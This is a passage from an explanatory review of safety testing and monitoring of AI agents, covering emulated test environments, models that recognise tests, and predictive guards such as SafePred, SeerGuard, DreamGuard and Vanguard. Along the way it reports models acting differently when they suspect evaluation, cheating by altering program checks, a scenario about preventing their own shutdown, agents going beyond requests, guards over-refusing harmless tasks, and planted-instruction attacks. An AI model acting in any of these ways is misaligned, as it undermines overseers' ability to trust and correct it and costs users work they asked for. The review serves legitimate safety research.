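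Petri looks for a wider range of behaviour, including deception and resistance to oversight. In the first published trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each tested model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 seeds.

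More detailed simulated environments can bring out more harm. *ANCHOR* (2026) tests agents that work through a command line. Its auditor can generate workplace files, such as supplier emails and expense reports, and create working imitations of a company's databases and communication systems. These additions raised a combined score for harm and risk from 82.1 to 85.9. A separate score, closer to a measure of side effects, tracks how far the agent's work went beyond what the user explicitly requested. It rose much more, from 29.6 to 55.2. A test that simulates only a mailbox could therefore underestimate how often an agent does things nobody asked for.

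Emulated runs also have a use outside testing: Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, train a guard on them.

### Comparison with real software

Other benchmarks carry out the agent's actions. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests 13 agents in several environments, including copies of working websites and Android emulators. An Android emulator runs the phone's actual software on another computer, whereas a language model standing in for a tool invents the tool's replies. If an agent deletes a contact, the contact is gone from the emulated phone even if nobody foresaw the deletion. *BeSafe-Bench* also separately counts the runs in which an agent failed its task and still did something hazardous.

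Running software leaves evidence that a judge can check. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026), verifiers written for each case decide the outcome from the state of the environment, the record of tool calls, and what the agent said. In the payment example, a verifier could look for two transfers in the bank's ledger instead of relying on a language model to notice them in a long transcript.

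The choice of environment affects how safe agents appear, according to Li and colleagues. They also ran 12 models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The result was 0.10. The four benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk, and a model can be good at resisting planted instructions but bad at respecting limits, so the low agreement doesn't show that emulated tests are misleading. It does mean that a good result on one benchmark is weak evidence of a good result on another.

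Tests that run real software also have gaps. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) runs agents in executable environments and acknowledges that these can't fully reproduce the ambiguity of real workplaces, unreliable tools, or the pressure to finish a task at the expense of safety. To close these gaps, it proposes that researchers first add uncertainty and tool failures to the simulator, then move selected scenarios to test copies of real applications. Finally, they would monitor agents in limited real work, with a person approving any action that could have serious consequences.

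*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, likewise places emulated tools before access to real ones. That order makes sense because emulation can cover thousands of situations with little effort, and researchers can then rebuild the most worrying ones with real software.

### Do the failures recur with real tools?

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) points out that robotics researchers have long studied how behaviour in a simulator differs from behaviour in the world. It divides this difference into four parts: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how those actions change the world, and how the test scores the result. An emulated payment system could differ from the real one in any of these ways. For instance, the real bank might ask for a second confirmation, and an agent that pays twice in the emulator might stop when it sees that request.

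The most direct evidence comes from the ToolEmu paper, which reports that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were valid real-world risks. If a developer fixed every failure such a test reported, roughly three in ten fixes would therefore address something that wasn't a real risk. That error rate is tolerable when searching for possible risks, but too high for measuring precisely how often an agent fails. The percentage also doesn't account for harms the test missed.

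Zhou and colleagues had annotators examine 100 of their runs. The simulated tools were free of critical errors in 94% of them, and the simulated users were believable in 92%. If the sample is typical, critical tool errors could account for at most 6 percentage points of the 62% risk rate. But a simulated reply without obvious errors can still differ from what a particular company's software would return.

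Comparing an imitation with recorded use of the real tool is a stricter check. *MCP-Persona* (2026) does this for 14 tools from Lark, an office application, using 50 recorded interactions, half of them successful and half failed. Before replaying each interaction, the researchers reconstruct the state of the real system and load it into the simulator. Otherwise the simulator might fail only because it lacked a user who existed in the real system. These simulated tools run as code, which takes more work to prepare than a description for a language model.

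Such a check tests the tool's replies, but not whether the agent would make the same mistake with real tools. To test that, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same tasks with both emulated and real tools, then count the failures that occur in both. Zhou and colleagues leave the use of real tools to future work, and they caution against treating simulated users and tools as full replacements for real ones.

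### Do people agree with the judge?

Zhou and colleagues asked experts in the relevant fields to assess 100 runs independently. The model judge identified risks with 90% accuracy, and its scores had an average correlation of 0.8 with the experts' scores. If 62% of those runs were risky, a judge that called every run risky would be 62% accurate. The model judge is clearly better than that, but with a sample of 100 runs, its measured accuracy could be several percentage points too high or too low.

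In the main experiments, one model, GPT-4o, played the user, wrote the tools' replies and judged the result, so a misunderstanding that affected all three roles could go unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with a different model as user and judge and found the same overall trends.

Scoring is harder in Petri, where the judge rates transcripts on 36 scales, some as broad as "misaligned behavior". When Anthropic had one judge score the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. GPT-5 may also have favoured OpenAI models when judging. It gave three of them lower misalignment scores than other judges did, but its scores for the remaining models were closer to those of the other judges.

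Anthropic addresses this by averaging several judges' scores and having each judge extract quotations from the transcript before scoring it, which makes the judge less likely to invent details. It also recommends that people read a sample of transcripts before relying on the scores.

Another remedy is to avoid a model judge. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) uses simulated financial transactions with fixed conditions for failure. It distinguishes between what the agent says, the violations it attempts and the violations that take effect. In the supplier example, a few lines of code could detect a second payment of the same bill, but code would be much worse at deciding whether a forwarded email revealed too much about a staff complaint.

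### What an invented reply can hide

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) name three ways a simulator can go wrong. It can produce a plausible but incorrect change, such as a transfer from an account with too little money. It can give a reply that is inconsistent, for example with a total that doesn't match the amounts. Or it can fail to carry forward an earlier change, which they call state drift.

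State drift could spoil the payment test. Suppose the agent checks the balance after the first transfer, and the emulator omits the payment and returns the old figure. The agent could reasonably conclude that the transfer had failed and send the money again. The judge would then record a double payment caused by the emulator's error.

A simulator can also give a correct reply but get the new state wrong. One model that Liu and colleagues tested gave the exact reply for 80% of actions that changed one or two stored values, but the exact new state for only 22%. An agent or judge that sees only the reply would miss the error. Liu and colleagues propose giving the simulator the complete current state and the tool's program code at each step, so that it doesn't have to reconstruct the state from the conversation. That should reduce drift, but someone has to write the code, and avoiding that work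 was a main reason for using an emulator.

An emulator can also report success too readily. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) gives an agent four tools that would help with a harmful task and four that wouldn't. Each call gets a well-formed reply, and the run continues as if the call had succeeded. The paper's justification is that the test measures whether the agent is willing to act, not whether the attack would work. This holds for willingness, because the agent has already made its choice when it issues the call. The reply matters more when testing for accidents. For example, a real bank might warn that an identical payment went out two minutes earlier, and an agent that read the warning might stop.

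Even a careful emulator leaves out some of the disorder of real systems. Imgrund and colleagues note that a text-based simulator gives a single outcome for a program whose real outcome varies with timing. Anthropic warns that Petri's auditor may not imitate complex software or large calculations well.

The emulator also has no information about a particular workplace beyond the notes it is given. In the mailbox example, the supplier's newsletter is also a payment reminder, but an emulator would include that only if the scenario's author had thought of it or the model happened to make it up. If the agent and the emulator have learned the same wrong idea of what a tool does, the emulator will return the result the agent wrongly expects, and the run will look safe. Emulated tests are therefore better at finding an agent's general habits, such as paying without checking for duplicates, than at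 finding hazards specific to one office's mailbox.

### When the agent suspects a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation is probably a test. According to Anthropic, many capable models can recognise tests and behave differently in them, which can make the models look safer than they are.

Invented scenarios contain many clues that they are not real. Anthropic found messages dated 2024 in tests of models trained on later data. It also compared the auditor's imitation of human users with real conversations. The word "curious" was 233 times more frequent in the auditor's messages, which contained 5.8 times as many questions.

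For the second version of Petri, Anthropic added a classifier that reads each of the auditor's moves and sends back implausible ones for rewriting. It also rewrote the seeds with more concrete detail. Together, the two changes reduced the rate of suspicion in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced it by 37.2%, and the new seeds alone by 21.7%. These figures cover only suspicion that a model states. Anthropic expects unstated suspicion to fall too but has no firm evidence of how much.

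The rate of bad behaviour stayed about the same for most models, but several took fewer drastic steps that nobody had requested. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the more realistic scenarios put the temptation later in the run, among routine material, where some models missed it. A lower score could then mean only that the model missed the opportunity. The same could happen in the payment test if the emulator put the reminder among 200 other messages and the agent never opened it.

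*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) assesses realism by showing a judge two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asking which is real. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the test transcript half the time. With standard Petri, the judge picked it 4.6% of the time. This rose to 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and program code.

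In the tests, a model was asked to fix a program without altering the program's checks, one of which was impossible to pass. Making the tests more realistic didn't significantly change how often the model cheated by altering the checks. Suspicion may have little effect on this kind of cheating. But the judge still identified the test about two times in three, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real. The experiment had 50 runs per condition, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, tested model and judge.

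Using real prompts and tools doesn't help much when the scenario itself is strange. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, they left the success rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and tools brought it to 19.3%. Tests for everyday accidents probably suffer less from this problem, because they involve more ordinary requests, such as paying a supplier. Tool replies were inconsistent slightly more often with the real materials, probably because the auditor had more detail to track.

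Dish, a later add-on to Petri, runs the tested model with the system prompt and surrounding software of a real product. The auditor still writes the user's messages and the tools' replies, so the errors that Liu and colleagues describe can still occur.

Artificial scenarios can also make a model look worse than it is. In one set of Petri tests, models working inside an invented company sometimes tried to report it to outsiders for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the company's documents called this harmless. Anthropic concluded that the models were responding partly to the story's narrative pattern. Test results can therefore err in either direction. Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

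Models also sometimes mistake real use for a test. Kissane and colleagues gave two Claude models harmful requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, and in about 1% of cases the models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. An agent that made this mistake in a real mailbox might be less careful, because it would expect its actions to do no real harm.

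## How does a guard predict the outcome of the next action?

A guard that checks an agent during real work has to predict what one proposed action will do to an actual mailbox while the agent waits. An emulator can instead invent a mailbox to suit a scenario.

The technique began as a way to make web agents more useful. In WebDreamer (2024), a language model describes the page that would follow each of several candidate actions, and the agent takes the action with the best predicted result. A guard must also be able to reject every candidate, because, as Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, agents in such systems have to take one of the candidates even when all of them are bad.

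### From a screen to a risk score

SafePred, the guard that Chen and colleagues built, works with agents that operate a computer through its windows and menus. For each proposed action, its world model receives:

- the current screen, as a compact text description of the windows, buttons and fields
- the proposed action
- the user's goal
- the safety rules
- the agent's most recent steps, up to seven in the experiments
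- the agent's current plan

The prompt also includes the agent's reasoning for the action. This helps the world model identify what the agent intends, but a mistake in that reasoning could carry over into the prediction.

The world model then makes two predictions in ordinary language. The short-term prediction describes the visible change, such as a dialog opening or a file being saved. The long-term prediction describes the effect on the rest of the task: whether the action advances it, creates an obstacle, causes something irreversible or departs from the user's goal. In words:

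short-term prediction, long-term prediction = W(screen, action, goal, rules, recent steps, plan)

broken rules, explanations = W(screen, action, both predictions, rules)

risk score = φ(broken rules)

W is the world model and φ is a fixed function. One prompt covers the predictions, the rule check and any advice to the agent.

The long-term prediction goes straight from the proposed action to a summary of the likely consequences, without a rollout of the screens in between. Chen and colleagues chose this because errors build up over a chain of predicted screens, and because the environment can change at any step.

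Suppose the mailbox agent proposes to delete everything older than five years. The short-term prediction might be that the old messages will disappear and a notice will confirm the deletion. The long-term prediction might be that nobody can recover them and that some may be records the office needs. The world model would then compare these predictions with the rule against destroying the only copy of a signed document. The screen doesn't show that the mailbox holds the only copy of the signed lease, so the result depends on whether the world model counts a possible loss as a violation.

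The agent can take an action if its risk score is no higher than a threshold, which is 0.7 in the worked examples. In those examples, every accepted action scores 0 and every rejected action scores 0.8, whether it breaks one rule or two. The score there is therefore a yes-or-no flag, not an estimate of how likely or how large the harm is.

When the guard rejects an action, the agent receives an explanation of the predicted harm and a suggested alternative. The agent then rewrites its plan, so that it is less likely to return to the same idea a few steps later, and proposes another action, up to a fixed number of attempts. This feedback helps only if the agent uses it properly, and Zhao and colleagues found that even a reliable prediction doesn't always lead to a safer action.

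In one example, a user wants the agent to write and test a script that makes a folder read-only. The agent is about to run the script with administrator rights, which will bring up a password prompt. The world model predicts that the agent will type the literal word "password". SafePred rejects the action because the guess would probably fail and could leave a password in a log. On its next attempt, the agent stops at the prompt and waits for the user.

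In another example, which involves no obvious harm, an agent trying to create a bookmark folder keeps opening and closing the same dialog. SafePred also gives this a score of 0.8, because the repetition breaks its general rule against drifting from the user's goal. The guard then suggests opening the bookmark manager to check whether the folder exists. Correcting unproductive actions as well as dangerous ones may help explain why SafePred also made agents more successful.

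### What SafePred improved

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks. OS-Harm's tasks use ordinary desktop programs and include both planted instructions and situations where the agent's own mistakes could cause harm. WASP plants instructions on GitHub and Reddit pages to test whether a web agent follows them. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety rules, and success is the share it completed.

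| Guard | OS-Harm compliance | OS-Harm success | WASP compliance | WASP success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

HarmonyGuard is a reactive guard that also checks actions against written rules and gives the agent feedback. Both it and SafePred used the language model Qwen3-Max, so a stronger model can't explain the difference between the two guards. Qwen3-Max's strength could explain part of the improvement over the unguarded agent, which had no second model to advise it.

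Judging from the percentages, OS-Harm had 100 tasks and WASP had 84, so SafePred complied on six more tasks than HarmonyGuard on OS-Harm and four more on WASP. It also succeeded on 11 more tasks on OS-Harm and 18 more on WASP. Prediction seems to have helped the agent finish its work at least as much as it helped the agent follow the rules.

SafePred's largest gain in compliance over the unguarded agent came on WASP, where the danger is an attack. Resisting a planted instruction may require little foresight. In one OS-Harm example, the agent's task is to set tab stops, and a document contains a request to email the user's login details to a stranger. A guard can reject the email because it is unrelated to the task, without predicting what the stranger would do. Deleting the lease is harder to catch, because the agent's task in that case includes deleting old mail.

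Chen and colleagues also had guards label individual actions from recorded WASP runs. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 4.5%. HarmonyGuard was right 89.5% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. A reactive open model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, was right 89.4% of the time, with a lower false alarm rate of 2.5%. Predicting the consequences therefore made little difference on single actions.

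At a false alarm rate of 4.5%, an agent taking 20 harmless actions would have about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. With SafePred, each false alarm leads to a revision rather than the loss of the whole task. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei, 2026) found that current guards can judge isolated actions well but still leave safety gaps when they oversee complete tasks.

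The experiments have other limits. The agent was GPT-4o, a 2024 model that completed only 22 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks without a guard, so a stronger agent might benefit less from one. The agent proposed one action at a time, so the experiments tested rejection and revision but not choosing among alternatives. A language model judged compliance on both benchmarks and success on OS-Harm. Fixed rules determined success on WASP, so the WASP success rate is easier to trust.

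On OS-Harm, SafePred also raised the average number of tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, from about 133,000 to 248,000. It roughly tripled average latency, from 78.5 to 232.6, presumably in seconds per task. HarmonyGuard was about as slow, at 234.8, but used fewer tokens, about 159,000.

### How much evidence concerns delayed harm?

To test SafePred on delayed harm, such as the broken Python installation, Chen and colleagues selected 44 OS-Harm tasks, made up of 22 tasks and a variant of each. In these tasks, an action could, for example, hide future problems or make the agent's work harder for people to review.

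These tasks left little room to improve compliance, since the agent followed the rules in 41 of 44 (93.2%) without any guard. It followed them in all 44 with either SafePred or the general safety prompt, but with the prompt it completed only one task.

The published success rate on these tasks appears to be wrong. The paper's table gives SafePred a success rate of 35.0%, but no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives that percentage: 15 would be 34.1% and 16 would be 36.4%. It is, however, exactly SafePred's success rate on all 100 OS-Harm tasks. The other published percentages allow a calculation of the missing figure:

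- successes on all tasks: 35.0% of 100 = 35
- successes on short-term tasks: 42.9% of 56 = 24
- successes on long-term tasks: 35 − 24 = 11
- success rate on long-term tasks: 11 / 44 = 25.0%

The unguarded agent completed 10 of the 44 tasks, so SafePred's gain is one task. The same calculation also gives 11 for tasks that were both successful and compliant, where the table prints 34.0%. These counts are calculated from the published percentages, and Chen and colleagues do not report them.

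The error also affects a test of SafePred's parts. The paper reports 22.7% success on long-term tasks without the long-term prediction, compared with 35.0% for the full system. With the calculated figure, the drop is from 11 tasks to 10, which could easily be chance. Compliance fell from 44 tasks to 41, which is somewhat better evidence that the long-term prediction matters.

SafePred still did much better here than HarmonyGuard, which left compliance at 41 tasks and reduced successes from 10 to 3. The results suggest that SafePred can guard against delayed harm without stopping the agent from working. But they provide little evidence of how much harm it prevents, because the unguarded agent broke the rules in only three tasks.

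### Training a smaller predictor

A smaller model would cost less to run, but it may predict consequences badly without special training. Chen and colleagues collected 1,575 examples of larger models' predictions on OS-Harm and used most of them to train a small open model, Qwen3-8B. The trained model, SafePred-8B, achieved 94.0% compliance and 23.0% success. Its training examples came from the same benchmark as the test, so these scores don't show how it would handle unfamiliar tasks. The general safety prompt achieved slightly higher compliance, 95.0%, without a predictor.

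*SeerGuard* builds on this training to guard agents that operate phones. The guard first screens the user's instruction. It should reject "Factory reset my phone" but accept "Share the first image in the album", because whether sharing is dangerous depends on which image comes first. Then, before each tap or swipe, its world model takes the screenshot and the proposed action, predicts in text what will happen next, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a short reason. It doesn't generate an image of the next screen, because that takes much more computation and safety rarely depends on the screen's exact appearance.

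The main obstacle was a shortage of examples of harmful phone use, which researchers can't easily or ethically collect in large numbers. The training set of 148,000 examples combines several kinds of material. Some are questions about what will appear on a phone's screen after an action, and 59,000 are general safety examples in text that don't involve phones. A language model that can read images added safety labels to recorded phone sessions, and the researchers collected a small set of risky operations by hand, including unauthorised payments. A language model also wrote ten safe and ten unsafe interactions for each of 100 popular apps.

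One of these invented examples shows how such a guard could become too cautious. The user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt, and the agent proposes to click the checkout button. The training label is "unsafe", on the grounds that the payment is unauthorised, even though the user asked for it. The paper's formula for the action check includes the screenshot and the action but not the user's instruction. If the guard doesn't receive that instruction, it can't reliably tell a wanted purchase from an unwanted one.

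*SeerGuard*'s main test used 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. The results table reports combined scores, such as:

risk-cost score = α × (high-risk tasks completed) + (1 − α) × (low-risk tasks refused)

A second score does the same for high-risk tasks refused and low-risk tasks completed. Each score is reported for several values of the weight α, so we can solve for the underlying rates. For example, the unguarded Qwen3-VL agent has a risk-cost score of 0.347 when α is 0.8 and 0.217 when α is 0.5. These imply that it completed about 43% of high-risk tasks and refused almost no low-risk ones. The table gives the calculated rates with and without the guard.

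| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% | 0% → 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% | 1% → 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% | 0% → 26% |

The guard prevented about two-thirds of the harmful completions, but the two stronger agents also lost more than a quarter of the harmless tasks they had been able to complete. *SeerGuard* describes the loss of usability as minimal, which is hard to accept for these two agents. A person might accept such a loss when an agent makes bank transfers, but not when it sorts newsletters.

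Almost all the protection came from checking actions. With only the instruction screen, the Qwen3-VL agent still completed about 38% of high-risk tasks. This is unsurprising, because the researchers found only 14 high-risk tasks where the instruction itself was dangerous.

The guard's special training mainly reduced unnecessary refusals. Without that training, the agent refused 29% of low-risk tasks, compared with 17% with it. The share of high-risk tasks the agent completed changed little, from about 14% without the training to 13% with it.

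On a separate set of 204 recorded runs, half of them safe, the trained model flagged 79.4% of the unsafe runs. Its other published scores imply that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. The same test supports the view that predicting a state is different from predicting risk. MobileWorld, a model trained from the same base to predict phone screens but not to judge safety, flagged only 51.0% of the unsafe runs, compared with 63.7% for the untrained base model.

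SeerGuard's action check took about 1.7 seconds and 3,400 to 3,500 tokens per step in a measurement on six tasks. Across the whole benchmark, the average task time with Qwen3-VL fell slightly, from 3.49 to 3.35 minutes, because the guard ended some tasks early. Completed tasks did not necessarily take less time.

### Predicting without words

*DreamGuard* avoids most of this delay by not generating text. An existing language model, Qwen3-4B, converts the task, the agent's observations and its actions into lists of numbers. A much smaller network combines these into a running summary of everything that has happened so far. The summary stays the same size however long the run becomes. In simplified form:

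predicted next state = f(summary so far, proposed action)

hazard score = g(predicted next state, action, task)

build-up score = k(predicted next state, action, task)

The hazard score estimates whether the proposed action would cause immediate harm, and the build-up score estimates whether the run is heading towards harm. In an example from the paper, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace, and later creates a public link to it. Each step can look routine, but together they expose confidential data.

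The network first learns to predict the numerical summary of what the agent will observe next. It then learns to predict risk, using runs in which each step has a safety label. It learns to raise its build-up score over the three steps before a harmful one. The targets for those three steps are about 0.26, 0.51 and 1, in that order. The harmful step also has a target of 1, and any steps before those three have a target of 0.

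During a run, DreamGuard averages the build-up scores in two ways, one with a longer memory than the other, and combines them with the hazard score:

S = 1 − (1 − w₁ × hazard) × (1 − w₂ × longer average) × (1 − w₃ × recent average)

The weights w set how much each score counts. A single high score can make S high, so a clear immediate danger can raise S without a history of warning signs. The guard blocks the action if the hazard score alone is high enough, and holds it if S passes a separate threshold. To set the thresholds, the researchers recorded the highest score in each of a set of safe runs, then chose a level that only a certain share of those runs would exceed.

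On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of risks that build up over several steps, DreamGuard had a recall of 96.3% and a false alarm rate of 3.7%. It had learned from other runs in the same benchmark, and the percentages are consistent with a test of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, with one error in each group. With the same thresholds, its recall on three other benchmarks was 74% to 77%, and its false alarm rate was 10% to 29%. Those figures are probably a better guide to its performance on unfamiliar work.

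On one of these benchmarks, the guard was also tested without the prediction step, so it scored the current state instead of the predicted one. Recall barely changed, from 77.2% to 76.1%, but the false alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 25.4%. Prediction therefore helped the guard recognise harmless actions more than it helped find harmful ones.

In another test, DreamGuard checked a GPT-5.1 agent's actions as it worked with simulated tools on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. The share of unsafe cases with a safe outcome rose from 18.8% to 72.9%, while usefulness on harmless cases fell from 94.2% to 90.4%. However, TS-Guard, which the paper classes as reactive, reached 66.7% with the same usefulness, just three fewer safe outcomes than the predictive DreamGuard.

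SafePred did much worse in the same test, reaching 41.7% on unsafe cases, and usefulness fell to 67.3%. On the recorded benchmarks, its recall ranged from 15% to 38% and its false alarm rate from 1.2% to 44.4%. This comparison comes from the developers of a rival guard, and most of the tasks involve direct tool calls rather than the computer screens for which Chen and colleagues designed SafePred. Even so, these results are a reason not to assume that 99.0% compliance on OS-Harm will carry over to other kinds of work.

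The difference in speed is also large. DreamGuard took an average of 25 milliseconds per check on a data-centre graphics processor, while SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds. For the mailbox agent, 1,000 checks would take 25 seconds with DreamGuard and about two to five hours with SafePred.

But DreamGuard's prediction is a list of numbers, so a person can't read it to learn what outcome it represents. The guard also has no written rules. If the office decided that complaints must never leave the building, it could add a sentence to SafePred's rules, but it would probably need new labelled examples and more training to teach DreamGuard the same thing.

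### When no proposed action passes

A guard's usefulness also depends on what happens after it rejects an action. SeerGuard ends the whole task, so one suspicious message could stop the mailbox agent from sorting the rest. DreamGuard stops the action but can't suggest a replacement, which its paper lists as a limitation.

Shen and colleagues built WAC, a web agent that does more to find a better action and needs no special training. A language model proposes several actions, sometimes with advice from a world model, which then describes the page that would follow each action. A judge model answers a fixed set of questions about each predicted page. The answers become a score of 0 if the action would fail, 0.5 if it would partly complete the task, and 1 if it would complete it.

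If the best score reaches a threshold, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, the model that proposes actions receives the judge's reasons and tries again. WAC keeps the best earlier candidates, so a poor revision can't replace a better original. On 56 tasks involving a classified-ads site, Shen and colleagues found that starting with a single candidate and relying on revision alone worked as well as starting with several.

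WAC did slightly better than WebDreamer. On 233 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of working copies of websites, WAC completed 24.5% and WebDreamer 22.7%. On 300 tasks on live websites, WAC completed 16.0% and WebDreamer 14.7%. Each difference amounts to about four tasks. With a different language model, WAC completed 37.5% of the classified-ads tasks and WebDreamer 33.9%, a difference of two tasks. WAC's lead in all three comparisons is encouraging, but each difference is too small to rule out chance.

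The extra checking also takes more computation. With three candidate actions, WAC makes three predictions and three judgements before the agent can act, and each round of revision adds more. Starting with one candidate reduces the first round to one of each.

Shen and colleagues present WAC as a way to avoid risky actions, but they measured whether it completed tasks, not whether it prevented harm. Its judge scores actions by how close they would bring the task to completion. If the task is to tidy a mailbox, permanently deleting every old message could receive the highest score because it would finish the task.

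WAC also limits the number of revisions. If no candidate has reached the threshold by then, the agent takes the highest-scoring one. This keeps a web agent from getting stuck, and it can undo many wrong clicks by going back a page. The same fallback would let the mailbox agent delete the lease even after the check had rejected every option.

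## Can a guard foresee harm that arrives many steps later?

Some harm depends on work the agent did much earlier. Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with an invented scenario in which one computer serves two projects. An agent first sets up lighting calculations for a video game, using software that depends on the OptiX 6 component and graphics driver R580. Later, the agent plans to install driver R590 to train a machine-learning model. The new driver makes OptiX 6 unavailable, so the update would break the game project.

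The update looks routine, and the model training would probably run well. The damage would be noticed only when somebody next worked on the game. To stop the update, a guard has to connect it with a much earlier setup step. Chen and colleagues designed SafePred's long-term prediction for this kind of delayed harm, but tested it on very few cases where an unguarded agent went wrong.

### Training a guard on how runs continue

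Xiong and colleagues' method, JANUS, trains a guard on many runs whose endings are known. Several language models produce these runs in an emulated sandbox. One writes the user's request, another describes the tools, and a third writes criteria for judging the outcome. An agent then attempts the task, and a reviewer rejects runs that don't show the intended risk.

Some of the runs involve malicious users or instructions planted in files and emails. In others the request is harmless and the agent makes a mistake, such as overlooking a dependency, assuming it has permission, or sending a message when the user asked only for a draft.

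Xiong and colleagues cut each run at key decision points. GPT-5.5 then labelled the part before each cut "safe", "potentially unsafe" or "unsafe", and summarised what happened afterwards. This gave 75,180 training examples, of which 34,100 were labelled safe, 22,415 potentially unsafe and 18,665 unsafe.

The guard, called Vanguard, starts from the small open model Qwen3-8B and learns two tasks. One is to forecast, in a few sentences, what the agent will do next and what will result. The other is to label the run using both the history and the forecast. For every training example, the model writes eight forecasts and then makes eight judgements from each. The rewards are:

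judging reward = 0.9 × label score + 0.1 × format score

forecasting reward = (1 − λ) × Sim(S, s) + λ × u

S is the forecast, s is the summary of what happened, and Sim measures how well they agree. The last term, u, is the average judging reward from the eight judgements that used the forecast. Xiong and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so half of a forecast's reward depends on its accuracy and half on whether it leads to correct judgements. Training then favours forecasts that scored above the average of their group of eight.

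In the driver example, one forecast might describe the installation and the start of training, and another might add that OptiX 6 stops working. Suppose the first scores 0.8 for agreement and 0.2 for usefulness, and the second scores 0.7 and 0.9. With λ at 0.5, the first gets a reward of 0.5 and the second 0.8. If only agreement were rewarded, the first would get the higher reward.

During real work, Vanguard writes a forecast and a judgement before each step, and blocks the step only if the label is "unsafe". A guard that only suspected a problem with the driver would label the update "potentially unsafe" and let it through. The training also cut the history to 6,000 characters, roughly 1,000 words. If the same limit applies during real work, the guard may not see the original lighting setup. The summaries describe the rest of a run, so a harm that appears after the run has ended, like the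 mailbox agent's late fee, enters the training only if GPT-5.5 recognised it.

### How much of the gain comes from foresight?

Xiong and colleagues tested Vanguard on four benchmarks, with Qwen3-32B as the agent. The average rate of unsafe outcomes was 39.7% without a guard and 7.1% with Vanguard. Six other defences, including a prompting technique that barely helped, averaged 23.0%. The best of the six was Qwen3-8B without any special training, at 16.0%. Vanguard started from that model, so its training cut the unsafe rate by more than half.

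The table compares versions of the guard on the two most relevant of the four benchmarks, LPS-Bench and AgentDojo. LPS-Bench tests whether agents that operate computers recognise risks in long plans, and Xiong and colleagues used 570 of its tasks. AgentDojo is the only benchmark for which they also report how much harmless work the agent completed, on 97 tasks.

| Guard | Unsafe outcomes on LPS-Bench | Harmless AgentDojo tasks completed |
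|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, no special training | 32.3% | 58.8% |
| Forecasting and judging trained separately | 48.4% | 63.9% |
| Trained without forecasting | 21.1% | 52.6% |
| Vanguard with forecasts switched off | 16.3% | 55.7% |
| Vanguard | 7.5% | 68.0% |
| Vanguard given the true future | 5.3% | 68.0% |

Vanguard reduced unsafe outcomes on LPS-Bench by 76.7 percentage points. The version trained without forecasting reduced them by 63.1 points, or 82% of Vanguard's reduction. The way Xiong and colleagues trained this version makes it harder to attribute the other 18% to foresight.

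This guard was trained without the forecasting task, so it lacked both the forecast and whatever the model learned by practising forecasts. Switching off the forecasts in the fully trained guard comes closer to isolating their effect, and it raised the rate by 8.8 points. That figure may still overstate the effect, because the guard had learned to judge with a forecast and then had to judge without one.

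A guard that writes no forecast can still anticipate harm. The training labels depend on where a run is heading, so a model that learns to reproduce them must learn something about the future. The comparison therefore measures only the value of writing the forecast down. Nobody has measured how much of the remaining 63.1 points also depends on looking ahead.

Forecasting also helped the guard avoid interfering with harmless tasks. The agent completed 66 of the 97 harmless tasks with Vanguard and 51 with the version trained without forecasting. The results of *DreamGuard*'s test without its prediction step were consistent with this.

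Telling the guard what would actually happen prevented only about 13 more unsafe outcomes out of 570. So on this benchmark, better forecasts would add little, and most of the remaining failures are errors of judgement. But a bad forecast may be worse than none. When Xiong and colleagues trained forecasting and judging separately, the rate of unsafe outcomes rose to 48.4%, more than double the rate for a guard with no forecasts. Perhaps the forecasts described the agent's next steps accurately but left out what made them dangerous, which could lead the judge to classify them as safe.

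Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance. A low unsafe rate also can't by itself show that a guard predicts harm further ahead, because the guard may just be stricter. A guard that stopped every run would presumably score a perfect zero on LPS-Bench. When Xiong and colleagues raised λ to 0.75, the average unsafe rate across three benchmarks fell to 3.4%, below the 5.2% for the guard that was given the true future, but the agent completed only 46.4% of the harmless tasks.

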